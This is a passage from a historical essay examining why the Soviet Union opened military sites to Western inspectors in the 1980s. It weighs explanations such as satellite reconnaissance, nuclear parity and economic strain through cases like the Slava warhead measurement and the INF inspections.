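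As Akhromeev had predicted, the announcement immediately raised new questions, even among Soviet officials. The Hoover article says it is hard to say that the disclosure had any effect on events, and judges that exchanging data on forces, with inspections, mattered more for the 1991 START treaty. Its claim that no official in the dispute thought the military burden unbearable is less convincing, because Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative, told the Politburo in December 1988 that because of this burden the country "could hardly solve anything important" in the economy.

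Gorbachev's recollections in his memoir, *Жизнь и реформы* (Life and Reforms), do not help much. He writes that only two or three people had access to the data on the military economy, that he overcame the resistance of the arms industry's leaders and published the data, and that military spending turned out to be 40 per cent of the state budget, not 16. But the figure his own government published in 1989 was almost exactly 16 per cent. Forty per cent of that year's budget would have been about 197 billion roubles, well above the CIA's highest estimate. The passage also omits his own part in the delay.

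### The case for openness in public

By 1988 Soviet officials were publicly stating much of premises 2 and 3. That September Vladimir Rubanov, a department head at the KGB's research institute, attacked the "cult of secrecy" in *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal. JPRS (1989), a US government series, published an English translation. Rubanov cited a letter in which Shevardnadze told the UN secretary-general that opponents of disarmament could use the lack of information to create myths and whip up the arms race. Rubanov added that the world would get answers about Soviet forces whether or not Moscow supplied them, "but hardly such as to favor us". He wrote that Soviet diplomats had for years disputed Western figures on the military balance but had to rely on them because they had no Soviet figures.

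Shevardnadze and Rubanov said that hostile people exploited Soviet silence for propaganda, which is slightly different from making a worst-case estimate. The difference matters because a cautious planner will lower his estimate when he gets reliable information, while a propagandist will look for another argument. Kokeyev and Androsov's remark about the "worst version" was nearer to premise 2. They also wrote that concealment had caused distrust and strengthened the "image of the enemy", but they were writing in 1990, when the Soviet Union had been admitting inspectors for more than three years.

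Rubanov proposed a principle of "identical secrecy", under which international law would hold states to the same degree of secrecy about military policy, the military economy and military technology. A country that was more open than the rest would gain a moral advantage, which would help make up for the risks. He plainly thought openness carried risks and wanted other countries to share them.

General Makhmut Gareyev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, took a similar position the same month when he announced plans to declassify information on the composition, strength and equipment of the armed forces. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Plans to Ease Armed Forces Secrecy*, he said this would improve public discussion at home and build mutual confidence with the United States. Further releases would follow as confidence-building measures with NATO grew, which suggests that the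 government still saw some risk in openness.

All these men had an audience in mind. Rubanov's article appeared while the KGB was seeking publicity. Motyl, in *Policing Perestroika*, groups it with the KGB's new newspaper column and the KGB chairman's unusually frank interview in *Pravda*. Rubanov was also writing mainly about Soviet society, and complained that secrecy protected bureaucrats from the public, held back science and cost money that nobody counted. He wrote that foreign specialists could now inspect important military installations, while Soviet journalists often could not get into institutions that dealt with housing or consumer goods.

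The *Los Angeles Times* reported that American satellites had already shown Washington where most of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were made and stored, but the Soviet public learned the details only from the treaty's published text. A member of the official peace committee in Volgograd said it was "rather a shock" to find that the city had a factory making SS-20 launchers. The committee had been telling foreign visitors that Volgograd was a city of peace with no weapons industry.

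The American newspaper brought up satellites here. Gareyev's reported reasons did not include them, and Rubanov's article never mentions them. Tsypkin wrote in 1990 that, according to the new thinking, national technical means had made secrecy obsolete, but in that passage he does not name anyone who had said so.

By the end of 1989, the KGB, the Foreign Ministry, Gosplan and other agencies had completed a review of the secrecy rules that came closer to premise 1. One of its principles was that the state should declassify information it had little chance of keeping secret, which would cover anything a satellite could photograph. But the review came two years after the INF Treaty, and officials could not apply the principle consistently because parliament had not passed a law on state secrets.

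Kokeyev and Androsov made a different case for inspectors in 1990, arguing that the Soviet Union needed them because satellites revealed too little. They praised national technical means for letting one state check on another without intruding on its secrets. But they noted that many states had no such systems, and that even the best could not rule out misunderstandings and disputes over treaty compliance.

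## What the Soviet Union opened and what it kept closed

Soviet officials often contradicted one another about secrecy, so the places they opened may be better evidence of their reasoning than what they said. If the argument about satellites is right, we would expect them to have started with places that satellites had already photographed and places where the truth was less alarming than Western estimates. We would expect them to have opened places where secrecy still hid something valuable last or not at all.

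In his 1990 study for the Pentagon, Tsypkin looked at several Western visits to Soviet military sites and concluded that the Soviet Union allowed access under three conditions:

- Western intelligence already had substantial information on the subject, or would probably get it.
- Disclosure served Soviet interests, by lowering Western estimates or at least by improving the country's public image.
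- The visit could not lead the West to any definite conclusion about Soviet capabilities beyond what it already knew.

Tsypkin does not say whether all three conditions had to hold at once, and almost any visit that received favorable press coverage would meet the second. He also derived the conditions from these visits, so the visits cannot independently confirm them. The cases at Semipalatinsk and aboard the cruiser Slava are a fairer test because he did not use them.

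Tsypkin relied largely on Pentagon publications to establish what the West knew beforehand, above all *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated annual booklet. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in several of the visits, used to bring copies to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019) reports that one official there exclaimed that the Soviet Defence Ministry did not let diplomats have this kind of information.

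### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and some of its officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small underground explosions at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Seismometers could help settle the question because they detect the vibrations from explosions. Instruments in Norway already covered the other Soviet test site, on an Arctic island, but they were too far from Semipalatinsk to monitor it equally well.

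Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, invited an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), to set up seismometers in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, who ran the project for the NRDC, says in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) that his team reached Moscow on 3 July 1986 with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it had no permission to go further. The team received permission only after he signed a memorandum stating that the research did not require recording weapon tests. The first station was about 180 kilometres from the test site. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, adds that the Americans had to agree to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed, which it did in February 1987.

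The seismologists recorded earthquakes but no nuclear explosions. Under these terms they could help show that the Soviet Union was not testing, but could not collect data on a Soviet weapon. This case fits the argument almost perfectly, since the truth was milder than American officials had suggested and the visitors learned little else. But it does not fit Tsypkin's third condition, because the West did learn something new from the stations.

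It is less clear that the Soviet leadership chose this outcome. Von Hippel recalls Velikhov telling him that Gorbachev wanted to drop the project after Politburo hardliners opposed it, and that Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), Velikhov said Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeev had given him permission beforehand. Both accounts could be true if Gorbachev agreed in private and then met more resistance than he expected. The Central Committee eventually gave formal permission and instructed its propaganda department to exploit the experiment.

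### The Sary Shagan laser

The 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power* claimed that the Soviet Union had "two ground-based lasers that are capable of attacking satellites in various orbits". It included a drawing of a domed building at the Sary Shagan test range firing a white beam into the sky. That year's National Intelligence Estimate described this capability with less certainty. Robert Gates, the deputy head of the CIA, repeated the public allegation in November 1986.

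On 7 February 1987 Velikhov suggested that Gorbachev invite Americans to Sary Shagan to see for themselves that the claim was wrong. In a response that Hoffman found among Kataev's papers, the Central Committee's staff objected that American visitors would quickly realise how old the Soviet equipment was. The committee rejected the idea on 12 February, less than three months after approving its resolution on military openness.

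This refusal counts against premise 4. Satellites had not revealed how well the laser performed, it was far less powerful than the Americans claimed, and the Pentagon was using the claim to win support in Congress for military spending. Soviet officials still preferred to leave the exaggeration uncorrected, as they did with the defence budget later that year. But in September 1987 they let members of Congress visit the Krasnoyarsk radar, where satellites had already revealed the treaty violation.

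Velikhov finally took Americans to Sary Shagan on 8 July 1989. Von Hippel called the laser "sort of a relic" and compared the lasers there to industrial ones that anyone could buy in the West. The only computer consisted of transistor boards wired together. He remembered that the staff had tried without success to bounce a beam off a satellite, although Velikhov said at the time that they had used the laser to track objects in space the year before.

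Tsypkin thought the visit proved less. The hosts would not say when they had designed the laser, and they did not let the Americans see other installations nearby. The old computers were no surprise, because the Pentagon had reported in 1985 that a shortage of advanced computers was holding back Soviet missile defence. He also warned that Soviet engineers had been building capable weapons from inferior parts for decades. The visit seriously weakened the Pentagon's claim about this laser but revealed little about the direction of Soviet research.

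### The congressional visits of August 1989

In August 1989, according to Kokeyev and Androsov, a delegation from the House Armed Services Committee, led by its chairman, Les Aspin, saw a laser and a missile base. That month American visitors also went to the naval base at Sevastopol and asked about the Tbilisi, the first full-sized Soviet aircraft carrier. Tsypkin compares what they learned with what the Pentagon had already published.

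| Site | What the Pentagon had published | What the visitors learned | What their hosts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas laser at a branch of the Kurchatov Institute, near Moscow | The laser's power was "impressive", but no laser weapon was likely before the late 1990s | It could blast a sheet of metal but had little direct military significance | Details of work on other types of laser |
| Command post for SS-11 missiles | Descriptions of much deeper bunkers for the Soviet leadership | The post was only 20 feet (6 metres) underground, and its procedures guarded against an unauthorised launch | Anything about newer missiles |
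| Tbilisi | It would have catapults and probably carry Su-27 fighters | An admiral said the same, and that the ship did not have nuclear propulsion | A visit to the shipyard that was fitting it out |

The Soviet scientists at the Kurchatov laser said they had arranged the visit to show that their interest was peaceful. They admitted that the Defence Ministry paid for the laser. They said that they doubted it would make a useful weapon, but that the military did not believe them. Tsypkin asked why the military would keep paying for a laser to learn that it did not work, and what was happening in the laboratory next door.

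The Soviet Union gave away little by showing the SS-11's command post. The missile was old and already being retired, so the post's depth was of little value to either side. The depth did surprise the visitors. Tsypkin argues that it can hardly have been secret, given how much the Pentagon had published about deeper bunkers elsewhere, but Washington could not infer the depth of every missile post from what it knew about the leadership's bunkers.

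The launch procedures were more important. Satellites could not show whether a Soviet crew could fire a missile without orders, and the officers tried hard to persuade their visitors that no crew could. Of everything the Soviet Union showed in these years, this disclosure best fits the claim that a country benefits from being open about what satellites cannot see. But the visitors had to take much of the explanation on trust.

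The carrier Tbilisi shows why it is risky to judge a disclosure by whether it matches an earlier estimate. When the ship entered service it had no catapults, and its aircraft took off from a ramp at the bow. If the newspapers reported the admiral correctly, he had confirmed the Pentagon's mistaken guess that it would have catapults. A visit to the shipyard might have corrected the mistake, but the yard also built other major warships, and visitors could have seen things inside it that satellite photographs of the docks did not show.

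The Soviet government also refused a request to visit the mountaintop facility near Dushanbe, which Soviet officials insisted was peaceful. Most American agencies suspected that it was a weapon, but it was a station for watching space, so a visit should have eased their fears. The government may have refused in order to protect modern equipment that visitors would have recognised, or it may have refused out of habit. In either case, the refusal is not what we would expect if Soviet officials opened places to calm American fears.

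### The warhead aboard the Slava

On 5 July 1989, three days before the visit to Sary Shagan, the Soviet navy let Americans measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard the Slava, a cruiser anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. Moscow wanted START to limit long-range cruise missiles carried at sea. Washington replied that nobody could verify such a limit, because nuclear and conventional cruise missiles looked the same. The experiment was meant to show that a detector could tell them apart.

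The KGB tried to stop it, but Gorbachev overruled them, according to a passage from Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* that Weapons and Warfare reprints. Yuli Khariton, who directed the laboratory that had designed the first Soviet atomic bomb, also objected because he feared that American weapon designers could work out the warhead's design from its gamma rays. Gorbachev overruled him too.

In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) reports that his team placed a detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. A KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce a ten-minute limit on the measurement, but they collected about 24 minutes of data by adding periods for setting up and calibrating.

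Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so measuring those energies shows which isotopes are present. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, reported finding uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. Traces of another isotope showed that the uranium had been in a reactor before the Soviets enriched it. The researchers concluded that such inspections did not reveal detailed information about a warhead's design.

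Russian weapons laboratories later disputed that conclusion, with some justification. Designers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California took the designs they knew, calculated the gamma rays each would give off, and looked for the best match. Cochran heard that they had identified the warhead's general type. Von Hippel says that Khariton "was right", but neither he nor Cochran thinks the experiment damaged Soviet security. Both men had helped bring about the experiment, so they had some reason to play down the harm.

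During the experiment, the Soviets also flew helicopters with neutron detectors past the Slava and detected the warhead's plutonium from about 70 metres away. Some months later, scientists at the Kurchatov Institute told Cochran that Soviet helicopters had been using the same method to count warheads on American ships. Demonstrating the method helped the Soviet case that verification was possible, but gave the US Navy a reason to shield its warheads.

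The warhead measurement is the clearest case in which the Soviet government opened something that secrecy still protected. No satellite could have recorded the warhead's gamma rays, and American designers learned something new from them. The Soviet government probably allowed the measurement because of the negotiations over cruise missiles, but it gained little there. START left the missiles out, and the two governments separately agreed to declare their numbers each year and to deploy no more than 880 each. The US government had opposed the experiment, partly because the Navy feared that Soviet inspectors would ask to board American ships.

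### What INF inspectors saw

The INF Treaty gave Americans much wider access than any of these visits. Inspections began on 1 July 1988, and American teams had 60 days to check the Soviet data on missiles, launchers and equipment. The treaty listed 133 places they could inspect. Lajoie, who headed the American inspection agency, stresses in *The INF Treaty* that it did not allow inspections "anyplace, anytime".

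Satellites had already photographed the bases, but the inspectors could open sheds and measure what they found. Soviet officers at first said that the SS-20 became unstable outside its sealed canister and that they never took it out. They later gave way, and the crew removed a missile and separated its two stages, which the inspectors measured and weighed with American instruments. At the Kapustin Yar test range, Lajoie's inspectors sheltered from a rainstorm inside an SS-20 canister. Four years earlier, as an army attaché in Moscow, Lajoie would have been in serious trouble for going within 100 miles of the range.

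After the first round, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, and their hosts had nine hours to get them there. On these visits, Americans inspected bases where the Soviet Union had replaced SS-20s with SS-25s, intercontinental missiles that the treaty did not ban. Because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter in Harahan's history, explains that the inspectors measured each canister from outside and compared the reading with one taken earlier from a known missile. They could also choose one canister for their hosts to open.

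The longest-lasting access was at Votkinsk in the Urals, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant for as long as 13 years and watch its gates day and night. Another of Harahan's chapters, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, notes that they could not go inside the plant. They measured railcars large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could look into an open canister. They could tell a banned SS-20 from an SS-25 by the length of its second stage, which was 2.87 metres rather than 3.07 metres.

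### Whether the inspections were cheap

The Soviet Union gave away little by disclosing where it had deployed the SS-20. Tsypkin points out that the missile's deployment areas no longer mattered once Moscow had agreed to scrap it, and that satellites had shown most of them anyway. In return, Moscow got rid of the American intermediate-range missiles in Europe and gained the right to inspect American bases and monitor a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

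The SS-25 makes the inspections look like a larger concession. Lajoie remarked that his inspectors were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty about shorter-range missiles. By checking the missiles leaving the Votkinsk assembly plant, the Americans could also count the SS-25s, which they could not have done by satellite. The Soviet Union was therefore giving up a current production figure for one of its most modern weapons.

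The treaty limited how much the Soviet Union had to reveal. The Americans could learn how many missiles left the plant and roughly what size they were, but not how the plant built them or how accurate they were. Soviet officials were still uneasy when the X-ray scanner arrived. In March 1990, after raising objections about the safety of the X-rays and the storage of the tapes, they sent three missile railcars away from Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them. The US Secretary of State protested, and by the end of the month the two governments had agreed on new procedures and scanning had begun.

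Tsypkin suggests that even the 13-year term was less generous than it seemed, because a new Soviet weapon took about that long to go from research to production. Inspectors would leave about when the next generation of missiles entered production. This is possible, but a simpler explanation for the 13 years is that the treaty allowed three years to destroy the missiles and ten more to check that neither side had made new ones.

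He thought the Soviet military disliked two other consequences more than the loss of secrets. Its officers would have regular contact with Americans, and factories that had always worked out of sight would have to allow for surprise visits. Neither consequence depended on how much satellites had seen.

### Publicity and deception

Publicity was certainly part of the purpose. Reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* went along on the 1989 tour, and the crew of the Slava had rehearsed for weeks. Publicity could also produce results. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall in *An appreciation* that in August 1986, soon after the first recordings from Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to larger American nuclear tests, provided the Soviet halt continued. The American halt never took effect, but the vote showed that a visit could influence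 the politicians who controlled military budgets, even if intelligence agencies learned little from it.

Opening a site to visitors could often both bring good publicity and lower Western estimates of Soviet military capabilities. These aims conflicted when the truth was reassuring but embarrassing. At Sary Shagan in 1987, Soviet officials refused to show old equipment even though it would have calmed American fears, so at that time they seem to have cared more about how the country looked than about lowering Western estimates.

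Deception is a more serious possibility. Tsypkin observes that a government can open a few sites to lower suspicion about those it keeps closed, and that inspecting so many declared sites would leave Western intelligence less time for others. But he rejects the idea that military openness was a planned deception. In his view, the Krasnoyarsk radar had been such a deception, and it had mainly strengthened American support for missile defence. He also thought that by 1990 the leadership was too confused to carry out such a long-term plan.

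Tsypkin's evidence on smaller deceptions is less reassuring. The Defence Ministry left civilian employees out of its count of Soviet forces in Germany, saying they received no military training, when in fact all of them did. The General Staff opened its restricted monthly journal to foreign subscribers at $45 a year, knowing that American intelligence had been obtaining copies for years. A retired Soviet general predicted that openness would spoil the journal. In mid-1988, Soviet officers also stopped publishing the books on strategy that Western analysts had long studied. Tsypkin attributes this mostly to confusion over Gorbachev's new doctrine, but analysts still lost a source of information during a period of greater openness.

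### How well the pattern fits

The visits are stronger evidence that openness did the Soviet Union little harm than that its leaders opened sites because secrecy was hurting them. Most of what visitors saw was old, due for scrapping or already known in the West, and none of the tours of 1986 to 1989 included a biological weapons plant. But any cautious bureaucracy under pressure to be more open would have started with its least valuable secrets, whatever it thought about Western estimates.

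Satellite reconnaissance also does not explain the timing well. Satellites had been photographing missile bases for more than twenty years before the Soviet government first let Americans into one, under the INF Treaty. The voluntary visit to the SS-11 base came a year later. Neither American satellites nor the laser's age can explain why officials refused a visit to Sary Shagan in 1987 and allowed one in 1989. It is more likely that the leadership had become willing to accept more embarrassment.

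Tsypkin concluded that visits to research facilities were the least revealing. An inspector who counts missiles at a base learns most of what matters about it, but a visitor to a laboratory sees only the equipment there. Whether a laser will become a weapon depends on results that the scientists may not mention and on plans that may exist only on paper. Before he died in 1989, the physicist Andrei Sakharov warned that many future weapons were still in laboratories "without anyone even knowing anything about them". He thought a ban on such research could never work, and proposed that military projects become open once they reached a certain stage of development.

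## Other explanations for the Soviet turn

American satellites were good enough to check the SALT agreements by 1972, but Moscow kept inspectors out of its military sites until 1986. Anyone who credits satellites with the change has to explain a delay of at least 14 years.

The Soviet Union did not always refuse inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Moscow accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they posed no threat to its military secrets. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, it agreed in principle to some inspections, though fewer than Washington wanted. At one stage of the talks on freezing missile numbers, it proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them. No American entered a Soviet missile base as a result of these offers, but they suggest that Soviet leaders judged each proposal by what inspectors might learn.

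The best reply to the timing objection is that satellites were necessary for the Soviet turn but not enough to cause it. By the 1970s they had made inspectors at missile bases fairly harmless, but Soviet leaders had no reason to admit any until something else made inspection useful. This is plausible but rather too convenient, because almost any event of 1985 or 1986 could be that something else. The reply works only if Soviet leaders would have refused inspection again, despite the same event, had satellites never photographed the Soviet Union.

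### Nuclear parity

Kokeyev and Androsov trace the early refusals to the fear of an American first strike, which made less sense once the Soviet Union had enough weapons to retaliate. American officials had understood the fear. A 1963 paper written for the US arms-control agency, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, named military vulnerability as the main Soviet objection to inspectors, because access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets.

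The parity explanation has the same timing problem as the satellite explanation, since Kokeyev and Androsov date parity to about 1970. They blame the delay on habit. They write that Western governments insisted on inspection so stubbornly in the 1950s that Soviet officials came to distrust the idea, and that this distrust grew into "a stable bias" that lasted until new politicians took over in 1985. The leaders before Gorbachev were also too frail or ill to rethink old policies. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe "the decrepit Brezhnev", the sick Andropov and the dying Chernenko. Habit and illness can explain much of the delay, but they explain it equally well whether satellites or parity had made inspection safer.

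Soviet confidence may also have come later than 1970. Two-fifths of Soviet silos were still easy to destroy in 1979, and the SS-25, a mobile missile that was much harder to target, entered service only in 1985. If fear of a first strike lasted until then, the parity explanation fits the timing well. However, Kokeyev and Androsov do not make this argument, and the INF Treaty let Americans inspect some SS-25 bases.

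For fixed bases, the parity and satellite explanations fit together, because satellites revealed where the bases were and parity made it less dangerous for the Americans to know. The explanations lead to different predictions for countries that have parity or are watched by satellites, but not both. If parity matters more, a weak state should stay secretive even when satellites photograph it every day.

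### Economic strain

The Soviet economy was slowing down. Output grew by 4.0 per cent a year between 1966 and 1975, but by only 2.2 per cent a year from 1981 to 1984, according to *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an assessment by the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence written two months before the signing of the INF Treaty. The CIA thought Gorbachev wanted arms control to provide "breathing room" while he rebuilt Soviet industry. Washington would not sign a treaty on mobile missiles without inspections, so on this account Moscow accepted inspectors to get one.

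One answer to the timing objection is that Soviet economic decline became undeniable, and began to worry the top leaders, only in the early 1980s. The political scientist William Wohlforth holds this view, which Trachtenberg sets out in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. Gorbachev certainly worried about the decline. Before he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he warned his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities".

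But the pressure was not yet acute in 1986, so the economic motive was mostly fear of future costs. The CIA believed that earlier investment in arms factories would let the Soviet military get most of the weapons it expected through 1989. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev assured the Politburo that "we should not touch our allocations for defense". The historian Vladislav Zubok, in Boston Review, dates serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty.

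Economic decline also did not dictate a single policy. The CIA reported that senior figures such as Andrei Gromyko and Yegor Ligachev doubted that arms control would restrain the United States, and might have preferred to spend more on weapons. Scholars still disagree about how much choice Soviet leaders had. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that changes in world production drove Soviet retrenchment and that the new ideas were a product of that pressure. English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that they neglect the people who had the ideas. The disagreement inside the Politburo favours English's view, since Gorbachev and Ligachev faced the same economy but differed over policy.

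Savranskaya and Blanton report that in March 1987 Moscow proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than Washington would accept. If Moscow had seen inspection only as a concession, it should have offered as little as possible. The offer may have been partly a bluff, because Moscow risked little by proposing something Washington was likely to refuse. Time magazine described how American negotiators then eased their own demands for on-site checks, although Reagan and other conservatives had long insisted on the strictest possible verification.

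Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is often part of the economic explanation. After an American test of SDI technology, *Time* suggested that fear of the programme might have made the Kremlin more flexible on verification. Podvig concludes from Soviet records, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, that the programme made arms control harder. He found that Moscow's main response in July 1985 was to approve large research programmes of its own, and at Reykjavik it withdrew far-reaching concessions when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

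Economic strain is compatible with premise 1 of the satellite argument, which concerns what inspectors would learn, and it supplies a motive that premise 1 lacks. But it competes with premises 2 to 4, because a government that needs a treaty for economic reasons will accept inspectors whether or not it thinks secrecy has inflated its rival's estimates.

### Gorbachev's beliefs

Zubok gives most weight to Gorbachev's own beliefs. Gorbachev had been a party secretary in a farming region and knew little about nuclear weapons before he joined the Politburo. During a simulated nuclear attack, he refused to order retaliation and said he would not press the button "even for training purposes".

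Horror of nuclear war cannot explain the change by itself, because Soviet military planners had long known that such a war would be a disaster. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 of a nuclear battlefield in Europe. The war plans had troops advancing 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that they would not manage even 50 and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Marshal Akhromeev and his staff, rather than Gorbachev's reformers, drafted the January 1986 programme for abolishing nuclear weapons. They expected the Americans to refuse it, and if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would still have its advantage in conventional forces.

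Gorbachev differed from the planners mainly in what he thought the Americans would do. On 18 January 1986 his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev saw no risk in ending the arms race, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". A leader who believes this doesn't need secrecy to guard against a surprise attack, even if no satellite has ever photographed his bases. This belief competes with premise 1 because it gives a different reason why the Soviets would lose little by being open. But Chernyaev was interpreting Gorbachev's thoughts, and Gorbachev also called the American Pershing II missiles in Europe "a gun pressed to our temple".

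Gorbachev's belief that nobody would attack the Soviet Union helps to explain why he gave up so much. He agreed to destroy 239 Oka missiles under the INF Treaty, although the Soviet Union had tested them only to 400 kilometres and the treaty's lower limit was 500. But the belief does not explain why he kept some secrets and not others. If he feared no attack, he had little military reason to hide the biological weapons programme or the defence budget, yet both stayed secret in 1987, and he was still defending secrecy about the budget in December 1988.

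### Velikhov's scientists

Gorbachev's adviser Velikhov led a committee of Soviet scientists who had close contacts in the West. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) credits them with helping to persuade Gorbachev that SDI would not work and that simple countermeasures would be cheaper than a Soviet copy. Velikhov had also brought the American seismologists to Semipalatinsk.

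In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a 1979 recording from seismometers in Norway. They had detected a 500-ton chemical explosion at the Semipalatinsk test site, 4,000 kilometres away, while waves from a magnitude 5.8 earthquake were also arriving. The earthquake hid the explosion at lower frequencies, but the explosion was visible at higher ones. The recording showed that foreigners could already monitor one of the Soviet Union's most secret sites. This is the closest known case of someone putting premise 1 to Gorbachev directly, though the evidence was seismic rather than from satellites, and von Hippel wanted to prove that a test ban could be verified.

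The scientists' influence had limits. The leadership turned down Velikhov's first proposal to open the Sary Shagan laser, and diplomats and officials did most of the work on the inspections agreed at Stockholm and in the INF Treaty. Von Hippel also took part in much of what he describes. Still, the scientists' role fills the gap in the satellite argument better than any other group's, because they brought knowledge of foreign sensors to a leader who was willing to listen. Brezhnev's government had its own satellites and knew roughly what they could do, but it had no comparable advisers pressing it to draw conclusions about secrecy.

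### Chernobyl and the decision of August 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before Moscow had announced anything. An American news agency then reported 2,000 deaths, while the Soviet government admitted only two. The government had failed to hide the accident, and its silence about the details had encouraged a wild overestimate of the deaths.

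Zubok sees the Chernobyl accident as a turning point that discredited secrecy and pushed Gorbachev towards the Stockholm agreement. The timing fits, since the agreement came less than five months later. But Gorbachev had already publicly accepted on-site inspection in January, so Chernobyl can at most have sped up a change already under way. The accident supports premise 4 if Soviet leaders applied its lesson about the harm done by secrecy to military matters.

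The Politburo debated inspections of conventional forces that August. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the historian Robert Service, report that Oleg Grinevsky, who headed the Soviet team in the European security talks, supported them because Soviet inspectors would learn useful things about American forces. Akhromeev objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Around the same time, Shevardnadze was telling military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough".

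At least some Soviet leaders did believe that openness would do little harm, but apparently not because satellites had already revealed everything. Satellites could not show what Akhromeev was ashamed of, and the politicians seem to have decided that exposing it would embarrass the generals more than it would endanger the country. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections could help Gorbachev supervise his armed forces.

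### Uncertainty about the other side

A newer explanation focuses on how little each government knew about the other's intentions. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that intrusive inspection is most attractive when a change of leaders or some other political upheaval has made a state less certain about its rival. On this view, a state sure of its rival's hostility will expect cheating and sign nothing, while one sure of its rival's goodwill doesn't need inspectors.

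Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without inspectors but only 3 with them, because it finds out sooner. Inspections themselves reduce its payoff by 1.

| Chance that the rival complies | Value without inspectors | Value with inspectors | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −8 | −2.7 | No treaty |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 2.5 | Treaty with inspectors |
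| 90 per cent | 8 | 7.7 | Treaty without inspectors |

Gorbachev's arrival may have made Washington less certain of Soviet intentions. According to Vaynman, Reagan's advisers were still arguing in September 1987 over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials were also unsure about American policy. In December 1986 they were studying how the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses in Congress might affect it.

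This helps to explain why the two governments wanted inspectors at a time when they trusted each other a little more, but it doesn't explain why Moscow thought it was safe to let them in. A new leader was not enough to change Soviet policy either. Andropov replaced Brezhnev in 1982 and Chernenko replaced Andropov in 1984, and neither change led to an agreement with inspections.

### Leaders and countries compared

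Like Gorbachev, Nikita Khrushchev wanted to move money from the armed forces to consumer goods and industry. He proposed complete disarmament, but with full inspection only at the end. He did not have parity, and American satellites had not yet revealed his bases. Leonid Brezhnev had parity, and satellites photographed his country constantly, but he did not seek deep cuts and never let inspectors into his missile bases. Gorbachev had parity and strongly wanted disarmament, and satellites had already photographed his country thoroughly.

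Three leaders are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that openness needed both a motive and a condition that made it safe. It cannot show whether that condition was satellites or parity, because the Soviet Union reached parity at about the time American satellites became good.

China is a better test, because satellites photograph it closely and it does not have parity. In the summer of 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found two missile silo fields under construction in China's western deserts, one with about 120 silos near Yumen and the other with about 110 near Hami. A third field was found soon after, and by 2023 the Pentagon counted at least 300 new silos. The photographs did not show how many would hold missiles. The head of US Strategic Command called the expansion "breathtaking", and in November 2021 the Pentagon forecast that China would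 have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. A year earlier, it had put the stockpile in the low 200s and predicted that it would double.

Visible launchers and alarming estimates have not led China to invite inspectors or publish its warhead numbers. In 2021 it had perhaps 350 warheads, against about 3,750 in the American stockpile, and it had long relied on uncertainty about the size and location of its force to discourage a first strike. Its officials also argue that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them first. Moscow had much the same reasons for secrecy in 1955. China's behaviour therefore fits the parity explanation better than the satellite one, though Chinese leaders may also expect the United States to arm regardless of what they disclose.

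Satellite pictures helped to end an inspection in North Korea. The government let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992, but their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. American satellite photographs then showed two sites that seemed to hold hidden nuclear waste. When the agency demanded access in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspecting the sites might have revealed how much plutonium it had really made.

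In 2010 North Korea wanted to reveal a strength, so it showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium at Yongbyon. Satellites had often photographed the building that housed it, but the images did not show what was inside.

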